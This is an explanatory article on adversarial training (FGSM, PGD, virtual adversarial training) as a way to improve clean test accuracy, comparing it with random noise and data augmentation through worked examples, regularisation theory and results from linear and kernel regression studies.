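# Adversarial Training as a Way to Improve Test Accuracy, Compared with Random Augmentation

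## What adversarial training is and what it is compared with

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, on inputs that have been slightly changed to raise the model's error. At each training step, an algorithm uses the model itself to compute these changes. The method grew out of the discovery in 2013 that changes too slight for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier misidentify the object in a photograph. It is best known as a defence against people who would exploit that weakness.

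Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give two reasons for adversarial training: to resist attacks, and to lower error on "clean" inputs, which nobody has tampered with. Results on clean inputs are mixed. Kurakin and colleagues lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, while *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reported a gain on unaltered recordings for two networks. Random changes to the training data, such as adding noise or cropping images, take less computation and need no knowledge of the model. The practical questions are therefore whether changes aimed at a model's weak points raise accuracy on ordinary data, and whether they raise it more than random changes do.

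### Training loss, test error and overfitting

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as θ. It takes an input x, such as an image, and gives a score to each possible label. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures the error in the output when the correct label is y. The loss is near zero if the model puts high probability on the correct label and large if it puts high probability on a wrong one. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights to lower the average loss on a set of examples. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, or how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

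The purpose of lowering a model's loss on the training examples is to get low error on new examples, which people estimate with a test set not used in training. The textbook chapter *Generalization* compares two students, one who memorises the answers to past exams and one who learns the patterns behind them. The first student does better if the exam repeats old questions, but may do badly on new ones. Like that student, a model overfits when its training error is much lower than its error on new data, and it underfits when both errors are high.

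Regularisation is the general name for methods for reducing overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues defined it in 2016 as any modification to a learning algorithm "intended to reduce its generalization error, but not its training error" (quoted in Jeong and Han, *Regularization*). Examples include weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training also acts as a regulariser. If so, it should help a model that overfits and hurt one that already fits its training data poorly.

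Data augmentation regularises a model by changing its training data. The chapter *Image Augmentation* describes it as making similar but distinct training examples through random changes. A random crop moves the object to another part of the frame, so the model depends less on position, and random shifts of brightness and colour reduce its dependence on those. The method relies on the assumption that the label is still correct after the change, as it is when a cropped photo of a cat still shows enough of the cat.

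### Adversarial examples, norms and the fast gradient sign method

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model's error rises. Some definitions also require the model to misclassify the input. Kurakin and colleagues include the output of any procedure meant to approximate the worst small change, whether or not the predicted label changes. This broader definition is more useful for training, because an input that only raises the loss still affects the weight updates.

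The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) credits Christian Szegedy and co-workers with discovering adversarial examples and coining the term. They also proposed adding such examples to the training set. They searched for the examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, which was so slow that training this way on a large dataset was nearly impossible.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

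$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

∇ₓL is also a gradient, but with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. It has one entry per input feature (for an image, one per pixel and colour channel), and the sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature slightly would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, as +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε and adding the result to x then moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

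The perturbation size ε is the largest change the method allows, so its meaning depends on how change is measured. The two most common measures are the L-infinity and L2 norms. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation δ is the largest change to any single feature, max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. FGSM uses an L-infinity limit. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derive FGSM by replacing the loss near x with a linear approximation and finding the δ within that limit that raises the approximation most. Under an L2 limit, the same derivation gives a step along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε, which changes a feature more when the loss is more sensitive to it.

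L-infinity and L2 sizes are easy to confuse. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 features, so an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 (8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale) can have an L2 length of about 1.74. Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, on MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits. They argue that people can still read the altered digits because the images are nearly pure black and white.

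For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights (2, −1, 0.5), so its score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and a positive score means "yes". The input (0.3, 0.5, 0.4), whose correct label is "yes", has a score of 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the classifier labels it correctly.

For a "yes" example, the loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of the gradient (−, +, −) are opposite to those of the weights. With ε = 0.1, the FGSM step is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), and the new input is (0.2, 0.6, 0.3). The score changes by −0.2 − 0.1 − 0.05 = −0.35, from 0.3 to −0.05, so the classifier now outputs "no". The usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), rises from about 0.55 to 0.72.

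The shift of 0.35 is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 3.5. No other change within the limit lowers the score further, because every feature has already moved as far as allowed in the direction that lowers it. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with n features and an average absolute weight of m, the score moves by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of features even though no feature changes by more than ε.

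If coin tosses choose the three signs instead, there are eight equally likely outcomes, which shift the score by ±0.35, ±0.25, ±0.15 or ±0.05. The average shift is zero. Half of the outcomes raise the score and make the example easier, and only one in eight changes the classifier's answer. An L2 step of length 0.1 against the same classifier would be roughly (−0.087, +0.044, −0.022), with most of the movement on the feature that has the largest weight. It would lower the score by about 0.23.

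### Projected gradient descent

For a linear model FGSM finds the worst case exactly. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so a single long step can land somewhere less harmful than the straight-line approximation predicts. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

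The attack begins at x⁰, a random point within ε of the original x. It computes the gradient at the current point xᵗ, moves every feature by a small step α in the loss-raising direction, and then applies Π, the projection. For the L-infinity norm the projection is plain clipping: any feature that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. The cycle then repeats. (The word "descent" is a little confusing here, since the loss goes up. The procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)

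Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack for training. On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of size 2. Seven such steps could move a pixel 14 units, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. Kurakin and colleagues had already used a version that starts from the clean image instead of a random point. To test whether a handful of steps gets near the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but their loss values were very similar. This is decent evidence that gradient-based search would not find much worse perturbations, though it cannot rule out a rare one.

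### Pure and mixed objectives

There are two main ways to put adversarial examples into training. Pure adversarial training uses nothing else:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the worst permitted change to each example for the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. In practice, the two steps alternate, one batch of examples at a time.

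Several people arrived at this within a short time. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) credits Nøkland, earlier that year, with the suggestion to train on the perturbed data alone, and gives the min-max objective in general form. Shaham and colleagues also published the general form that month. Goodfellow and colleagues had discussed the idea in 2014, but worked it out only for logistic regression. The pure objective is now mostly known by Mądry's name, because the 2017 paper combined it with PGD and showed that models trained this way withstand strong attacks. Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on them from 1939.

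Mixed adversarial training keeps the clean examples:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x_{adv}, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, α is the share of weight on clean examples, not the step size in PGD. Szegedy's team had trained on mixtures before, but Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the weighted formula and used FGSM to generate x_adv. They set α to 0.5, got good results and did not look for a better value.

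Studies mix clean and adversarial images in different proportions. Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions and gave each of those a weight of 0.3, so adversarial images carried about 23 per cent of the total weight. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) aimed to improve clean accuracy in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They kept every clean image, added its adversarial counterpart and weighted the two equally. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws the perturbation size at random during training, with extra probability on zero. When that extra probability was slightly higher, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.08 to 92.77 per cent.

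The choice between pure and mixed training matters a lot for accuracy on ordinary data. Pure training never updates the weights on unaltered examples, which are what the test set contains.

### How adversarial examples differ from ordinary augmentation

Adversarial training resembles data augmentation, and Xie and colleagues call their own method a type of it, but adversarial examples depend on the model's current weights. Random crops don't depend on the model, so they can all be prepared before training. When the weights change, an old adversarial perturbation may no longer exploit a weakness, so the training loop has to compute new ones. The algorithm of Kurakin and colleagues does this at every training step, using the current network.

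Adversarial training and random augmentation also differ in how their inputs relate to the test set. People choose crops, flips and colour shifts because they expect similar variation in the test images. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial examples as inputs that are "unlikely to occur naturally" but that expose flaws in the model's boundaries between classes. It is far from obvious why training on such inputs should help with natural ones. Shaham and colleagues hope that many test points lie close to training points of the same class, so that a model with stable output around each training point will classify more test points correctly.

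Unlike random noise, an FGSM perturbation can also reveal the correct label, because FGSM uses that label to compute it. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 88.7 per cent of FGSM-altered ImageNet images at ε = 8, but only 76.6 per cent of the unaltered ones. The network had learned to infer the label from the perturbation, which does not help on ordinary test images. The researchers call this label leaking. Their remedy was to step towards the class that the network considers least likely, which does not require the true label.

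### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked test examples that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb them within a stated limit. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3 per cent. At ε = 8, its accuracy was 56.1 per cent against FGSM, 50.0 per cent against seven-step PGD and 45.8 per cent against twenty-step PGD. Any one attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may lower it. Robust accuracy also depends on the perturbation limit. One network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* scored 92.08 per cent on clean images, 80.44 per cent at a limit of 2/255 and 43.45 per cent at 8/255.

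Clean accuracy, rather than robust accuracy, is the measure of whether adversarial training makes a better classifier for everyday use. Training against strong attacks can raise robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2 per cent on clean images with ordinary training, and less with adversarial training.

### What adversarial training competes against

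What it means to claim that adversarial training "improves accuracy" depends on the baseline. Four comparisons appear in the literature, often without a clear label, and an improvement in one is little evidence of an improvement in the others.

The easiest comparison is with training that uses little or no augmentation. With adversarial training, Shaham and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 99.09 to 99.33 per cent on MNIST, and from 90.79 to 91.36 per cent on CIFAR-10. For the CIFAR-10 baseline, however, they took a publicly available network and disabled the module that randomly flips images left to right. Sergey Zagoruyko, who published the network, reported an accuracy of 92.45 per cent. Shaham and colleagues used a variant, so flips may not account for the whole difference, but on these figures random flips improved accuracy more than the adversarial examples that replaced them. They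 also ran no test with random noise. A gain of this sort is evidence that perturbing the inputs regularises the network, but it doesn't show whether the perturbations had to be adversarial.

Comparing adversarial training with random noise of the same size tests whether the direction of the perturbation matters. The training procedure is the same except that random numbers replace the gradient, so any remaining advantage must come from the direction. Goodfellow and colleagues think of adversarial training as picking, from all the noisy versions of an input, the ones that are hardest for the model. If so, the noise control tests whether picking them is worth the extra computation.

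Random noise can be "the same size" as an adversarial perturbation in one norm but not in another. Goodfellow and colleagues tried two kinds of noise, one that adds either +ε or −ε to each pixel and one that draws each change uniformly between −ε and +ε. Both have the same L-infinity limit, but the uniform noise has a typical L2 length only about 58 per cent as great, because most of its changes are well below the limit. Kurakin and colleagues also tried bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of half ε, which is weaker still. Only the ±ε noise matches an FGSM perturbation in both norms. Comparing FGSM with weaker noise gives adversarial training an advantage in perturbation strength that is unrelated to direction.

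Strong random augmentation is much harder to beat on some datasets. RandAugment applies several randomly chosen operations, such as rotations and colour changes, to each image. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), it raised clean accuracy from 90.25 to 95.77 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 64.82 to 74.20 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Those gains are many times larger than the one Shaham and colleagues reported, although the networks differ. On ImageNet the same method lowered accuracy slightly, from 69.48 to 68.85 per cent, so a fair comparison needs a strong augmentation that suits the data. It also matters whether adversarial examples replace the augmentation or are added to it. The baseline of Xie and colleagues already included AutoAugment, a set of image transformations chosen by automatic search,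 and their adversarial runs kept it. Their experiment therefore measures what adversarial examples add to good augmentation, which is probably more useful to someone building a classifier than knowing whether they can replace it.

Adversarial training also takes more computation than random augmentation. FGSM needs one extra forward and backward pass for every weight update, so Shaham and colleagues expected training time to double. For PGD, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) gives the rule of thumb that training time is multiplied by the number of attack steps, so training with seven-step PGD takes about as long as seven ordinary training runs. Adding random noise takes almost no extra time. In a comparison with equal computation, the networks trained with random noise could therefore use the difference, perhaps for a larger network or for several networks whose predictions are averaged.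 Training for longer may not be enough. The accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet networks peaked at around 130,000 to 150,000 updates and could fall by a fraction of a percent after that.

The training runs used to search for a good ε should count toward the same budget. The bird-sound study tried five perturbation sizes. Xie and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 4 and highlighted the best result for each network. Each extra setting requires another training run and gives the method another chance to come out ahead by luck, so a random-noise or augmentation baseline should be tested with as many settings.

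## Theory: what adversarial and random perturbations penalise

Training on perturbed inputs has much the same effect as adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. For small perturbations, the penalty is easy to derive, and it differs between random and adversarial perturbations. The difference matters for test error because a penalty helps only if it discourages functions that predict poorly on new data, such as those that fit noise in the training labels.

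### What each kind of change adds to the loss

The calculation starts from a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near a training input x. With the weights and the label held fixed, a small change δ gives

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. Reversing δ flips the sign of the linear term, gᵀδ, but leaves the quadratic term unchanged.

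Random noise pushes each feature up as often as down, so the linear term averages to zero. If the noise is independent across features and has standard deviation s, only the diagonal of H survives the averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\delta)\big] \approx L(x) + \tfrac12 s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of H's diagonal entries and measures the total curvature of the loss over all directions. Noise of exactly ±ε in each feature has s = ε. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε has s² = ε²/3, so its penalty is a third as large.

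Christopher Bishop published this kind of analysis in 1995. As Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, summarise his result, Gaussian noise on the inputs adds a regularisation term that behaves like Tikhonov regularisation when the noise is small. Tikhonov regularisation is an older family of methods that penalise functions for changing quickly. The link is easiest to see with the squared loss. If the model outputs a number f(x) and its error is r = y − f(x), then averaging the squared error over the noise gives approximately

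$$r^2 + s^2\,\|\nabla f\|_2^2 - s^2\, r\,\mathrm{tr}(\nabla^2 f)$$

The last term roughly cancels if positive and negative errors balance around the fitted function, which leaves a penalty on the squared slope of f. For a linear model with weights w, the last term is exactly zero and the slope is w. Training a linear model on many noisy copies of the data is therefore the same as ridge regression, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₂² to the squared error.

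An adversarial step makes the linear term as large as the limit allows, so nothing cancels. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, drop the quadratic term, solve for the best step and put it back into the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

The dual norm ‖g‖\* is the largest value that gᵀδ can take when δ has norm 1. Under an L-infinity limit, every feature can move by ε and contribute ε|gᵢ|, so the dual norm is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries. The L2 norm is its own dual. Under an L1 limit, which bounds the sum of the absolute changes, the best step changes only the most sensitive feature, and the penalty depends on that feature alone.

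FGSM thus amounts to an L1 penalty on the input gradient. Lyu and colleagues find this penalty unnatural because it does not treat all directions equally, and they prefer the L2 version. They also expand the L2 version one order further, approximating the Hessian by the product of the gradient with itself. This adds a term of the same form as the noise penalty to ε‖g‖₂. An L2 adversarial step therefore roughly combines the effect of noise with a penalty on the slope of the loss. However, the matching noise has standard deviation ε in every feature, so with n features it is about √n times as long as the adversarial step.

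The penalties also scale differently with the perturbation size ε. Halving ε halves the adversarial penalty but cuts the noise penalty to a quarter, so noise has almost no effect when perturbations are small.

Adversarial perturbations change the score far more than random ones when there are many features. Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a perturbation of ε = 0.01 per input. The adversarial perturbation moves every input in the harmful direction, so the score changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. With random signs, the 10,000 contributions of ±0.0001 mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of the adversarial shift. Fewer than one in a million random draws would move the score by 0.05 or more in the harmful direction.

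The gap between adversarial and random perturbations is larger in the loss than in the score. Suppose the input has the label "yes" and a score of 0.5, so the logistic loss is 0.474. The adversarial step lowers the score to −0.5 and raises the loss by 0.5. The linear term accounts for 0.378 of this rise, and the linear and quadratic terms together account for 0.495. Random signs raise the average loss by about 0.000012. They would need ε = 1 to move the score by a typical 1.0, which for an image means changing each pixel by the full range from black to white.

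Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the adversarial loss is an upper bound on the average loss under uniform noise within the same limit, since the worst-case loss is at least as high as the average. A low adversarial loss therefore guarantees a low average loss under that noise, but the reverse doesn't hold.

### Logistic regression and L1 weight decay

In logistic regression, the adversarial loss has an exact formula. Write the label y as +1 or −1. The margin, y(wᵀx + b), is positive when the classifier is right, and larger when it is more confident. The worst L-infinity change lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the adversarial loss is

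$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^{\top}x+b)\big)\Big)$$

(Goodfellow and colleagues print the formula with y outside the bracket, which is right only for y = +1.) L1 weight decay uses the same quantity, ‖w‖₁, but adds it outside the logarithm:

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-y(w^{\top}x+b)\big)\Big) + \lambda\|w\|_1$$

When the model classifies an example correctly and confidently, the term adds almost nothing to the loss if it is moved inside the logarithm. The table uses ε‖w‖₁ = 1 and λ = ε.

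| Margin | Ordinary loss | Added by the adversarial step | Added by L1 weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 1 |

At a margin of 5, adversarial training barely penalises the weights, while weight decay still penalises them at full strength. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call L1 weight decay the more "worst case" method. Lyu and colleagues likewise expect gradient-based perturbations not to over-regularise, because the gradient's size depends on how well the model already does on each example.

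Scaling up a model's weights doesn't remove the adversarial penalty, because it multiplies ‖w‖₁ and the margin by the same factor. The loss on an example can approach zero only if the example lies more than ε from the decision boundary in the L-infinity norm. The penalty therefore pushes the boundary away from training points that are closer than that. If the classes overlap or the model is too simple, no boundary can separate the classes while staying that far from every training point, so the penalty never fades. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training will then make underfitting worse.

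Their experience with a neural network on handwritten digits fits this account. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. L1 weight decay on the first layer left the network stuck at more than 5 per cent error on the training set, even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and smaller coefficients gave no regularisation benefit. This is partly because weight decay overestimates what an attack could do. With several classes, its penalty assumes that a separate perturbation could attack each class's score, whereas a real perturbation has to act on all the scores at once. Hidden layers make the overestimate worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to weight decay in general, since the team reports only the L1 form on one layer.

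### Virtual adversarial training and its random counterpart

FGSM needs the correct label. Virtual adversarial training (VAT), the method of Miyato and colleagues, does without it by looking at changes in the model's predictions instead of its errors. If p(x) is the set of probabilities that the current model gives to the labels, VAT looks for

$$\delta_{vadv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

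KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are identical. Training minimises the ordinary loss on labelled examples plus the average divergence at δ_vadv over all examples, with or without labels. In the divergence term, the predictions on the clean input are a fixed target, and the update changes only the predictions on the perturbed input.

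The FGSM formula does not work here because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so its gradient there is also zero. The leading term is ½δᵀHδ, where H is now the Hessian of the divergence. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The worst δ therefore points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, μ₁.

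Computing all the eigenvectors for an image would take far too long. VAT uses power iteration, which finds only the one it needs:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at δ = ξd, where ξ is tiny (Miyato and colleagues use 0.000001). Because the gradient is zero at δ = 0, the result is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale the result to length 1, and make it the new d.
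4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run K times in total.
5. Set δ_vadv = εd.

Each round multiplies d by H, which enlarges the part of d along the top eigenvector more than any other. Miyato and colleagues found no notable improvement from more than one round in their experiments. An update with K rounds takes K + 2 sets of forward and backward passes, so VAT with one round takes at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

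Random perturbation training (RPT) is the same method with K = 0. It keeps the penalty and the perturbation size, but the direction stays random. On average, a random step of length ε puts a squared length of ε²/n along each of the n eigenvectors, so the penalties are approximately

$$\text{VAT: } \tfrac12\varepsilon^2\mu_1 \qquad\qquad \text{RPT: } \tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{n}$$

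The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so VAT penalises the largest curvature and RPT the average curvature.

For example, suppose there are 100 dimensions, with one eigenvalue of 10 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.1. The trace is 10 + 9.9 = 19.9, and the average curvature is 0.199. VAT adds 5ε² to the loss and RPT adds about 0.1ε², which is about 50 times less. Multiplying the RPT penalty by 50 would make the two penalties about equal, but almost half of the RPT penalty would fall on the 99 directions in which the predictions hardly change. Halving the top eigenvalue would cut the VAT penalty by half and the RPT penalty by only a quarter.

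With the same numbers, one round of power iteration can be enough. A random direction in 100 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.1 along the top eigenvector. Multiplying by H raises that component to 1 and shrinks the rest to about 0.1, so after rescaling, d points almost exactly along the top eigenvector. This depends on the gap between the eigenvalues, and Miyato and colleagues caution that one round may not be enough for every dataset and model. There is some reason to expect a gap in classifiers with few classes. At δ = 0, H is built from the gradients of the log-probabilities, whose probability-weighted sum is always zero, so for a ten-class model H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, however many pixels the image has.

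If all the eigenvalues were equal, VAT and RPT would have the same penalty, and VAT's extra computation would bring no benefit. The theoretical case for the adversarial direction therefore depends on the model being much more sensitive in a few directions than in the others. It also depends on that sensitivity being a mistake. Miyato and colleagues assume that the true label probabilities change equally smoothly in every direction around an input. If the correct label really does change quickly along the top eigenvector, as it might between two similar digits, VAT smooths out a distinction the model should keep.

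A random direction also makes the weight updates noisier. Miyato and colleagues tested whether this could explain VAT's advantage over RPT on handwritten digits by averaging nine random perturbations per update and tuning the strength of the RPT penalty. RPT still did worse, so noisy updates were not the whole explanation.

### When the penalty lowers test error in linear regression

A heavier penalty is not necessarily a better one, and linear regression is simple enough for researchers to prove when an adversarial penalty helps. If the model predicts wᵀx and its error is r = y − wᵀx, the worst change pushes the prediction further from y by ε‖w‖\*. The adversarial loss is therefore exactly

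$$\big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_* + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) builds its analysis on this formula. Under an L2 limit, the formula's last term is the same ridge penalty that random noise with standard deviation ε gives. Adversarial training also adds the middle term, which is large on examples with large errors and zero on examples the model fits exactly.

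With L2 perturbations, the fitted weights closely resemble those of ridge regression. With L-infinity perturbations, they resemble those of the lasso, which penalises ‖w‖₁ and sets many weights to exactly zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues found the L-infinity and lasso solutions almost indistinguishable over a wide range of penalty strengths. They prove that the solutions match exactly if the outputs are positive, the features have mean zero and the fitted weights are small enough. For features distributed symmetrically around zero, the match is approximate.

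Ridge regression is equivalent to training with noise, so the L2 result in effect compares adversarial and random perturbations. In this setting, the two methods give similar models once their strengths are tuned.

Adversarial training and ridge regression behave differently when the model has more weights than training examples and ε is small. In that case, ridge regression leaves some error on the training data at any penalty strength above zero. Adversarial training fits every training example exactly, including the noise, until ε passes a threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues show how to compute. Among the exact fits, it finds the one with the smallest ‖w‖\*.

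A single example with y = 1 and an input of length 1 shows why. Let the weights be a times the input, so the prediction is a. Under an L2 limit of ε, the square root of the adversarial loss is |1 − a| + ε|a|. As a rises from 0 to 1, the error falls at rate 1 and the penalty rises at rate ε, so the best choice is a = 1, an exact fit, when ε is below 1, and a = 0 when ε is above 1. Random noise with standard deviation 0.1 would instead give a = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Training with small adversarial perturbations may therefore do nothing about noisy labels beyond selecting small weights.

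For larger ε, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a bound on the prediction error, measured at the training inputs against the true noiseless function. Suppose N examples with n features come from a true linear model with Gaussian label noise of standard deviation σ. If the features and true weights are bounded in size and ε is proportional to √(log n / N), then with high probability the error of L-infinity adversarial training is at most of order σ√(log n / N). The lasso has the same bound, but its penalty strength has to be proportional to σ, which is usually unknown. The smallest ε that the theorem allows for adversarial training does not depend on σ, because it is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both scale with the label noise.

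Adversarial training's advantage over the lasso is thus that it is easier to tune, not that its best error is lower. Experiments predicting a wheat trait from the plants' genes are consistent with this. With 1,000 genetic features, well-tuned lasso and L-infinity adversarial training both did much better than the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. With more features, the three methods performed similarly. Adversarial training with ε set by a rule from the theory, using simulated noise in place of the unknown real noise, performed about as well as a lasso tuned by a full search.

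Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, prove a faster rate under stronger assumptions. They assume more features than examples, only k non-zero true weights, and Gaussian label noise. They also assume a "restricted eigenvalue" condition, which roughly means that no small group of features is nearly redundant given the others. The error of L-infinity adversarial training is then of order k log n / N, and no method can improve on that by more than a logarithmic factor for every problem of this kind. Quadrupling the data cuts this bound to a quarter, but only halves the bound of Ribeiro and colleagues.

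The lasso also reaches this rate, so adversarial training only matches an established method here. But independent noise on the inputs of a linear model gives a ridge penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero. A second paper by Xie and Huo, *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024), shows that L-infinity adversarial training can set weights to exactly zero when their true value is zero. Sparse problems with many irrelevant features are therefore the clearest theoretical case for adversarial perturbations over random noise, although neither paper makes that comparison. The advantage comes from choosing a norm that suits the problem. If the relevant features come in known groups, such as genes that act together, Xie and Huo get a better bound by measuring perturbations group by group.

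*Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization* (Zuo, 2018) shows similar results for generalised linear models, which include classifiers such as logistic regression. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the weights found with FGSM approach the true ones at the usual statistical rate and behave much like lasso estimates. Unlike lasso estimates, they have an extra bias when positive and negative errors do not balance across the inputs.

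### Kernel regression and a direct comparison with noise

Kernel regression extends linear regression to curved functions by replacing each input with a large, possibly infinite, set of fixed features and fitting a linear model to them. The norm ‖f‖ of the fitted function measures the size of its weights on these features, and kernel ridge regression adds a multiple of ‖f‖² to the squared error.

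*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the features instead of the inputs. The worst-case loss then has the same simple form as before, (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where ε limits the change to the features. For common kernels, this is also an upper bound on the loss under suitably small changes to the input.

The error bound again shows that adversarial training is easier to tune. Let R be the norm of the true function and σ the size of the label noise. With ε proportional to 1/√N, the bound for adversarial training is of order σR/√N. Kernel ridge regression matches this if σ/R is known and used to set the penalty. Otherwise, its bound is of order (σ² + R²)/√N. If σ = 0.1R, then σR is 0.1R² and σ² + R² is 1.01R², about ten times as much. The proof covers the error at the training inputs and, in its basic form, assumes that the kernel can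 represent the true function.

In tests on several regression datasets, adversarial training with a default perturbation size ε did as well as or better than kernel ridge regression with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. On the Abalone dataset, both methods explained 57 per cent of the variance in unaltered test data. When Ribeiro and colleagues fixed ε at 0.1 to resist attacks, adversarial training explained only 38 per cent. So a good ε for clean data can be much smaller than a good ε for defence. In theory, the good ε for clean data also shrinks as the training set grows, because more data reduces the need for regularisation.

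Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, compare adversarial steps with random noise on the inputs. They derive what the fitted functions approach as the L2 perturbations and a ridge penalty λ both shrink. The limits have the same form for both methods, and they are equal when the noise's standard deviation in every feature matches the length of the adversarial steps.

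This result is consistent with the Taylor expansion, in which adversarial steps have a much larger effect, for two reasons. First, the noise is again about √n times as long as the adversarial step, so the adversarial step is still far stronger at equal length. Second, with a very small ridge penalty, the model fits its training data almost exactly, so the error r is close to zero. The middle term of the adversarial loss, 2ε|r| times the slope, then nearly vanishes, leaving only the part that noise also produces. Zhang and Li do not expect the match to hold for other norms, such as the L-infinity norm of FGSM.

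Both kinds of perturbation can lower or raise test error, depending on λ. Zhang and Li prove this for two nearby training points and a true function that is a straight line between them. When λ is about ε², both adversarial and noisy training beat ordinary kernel regression. When λ is much smaller, both do worse, because forcing the function to be flat around each training point makes it bend sharply in between. When λ is much larger, the perturbations make almost no difference.

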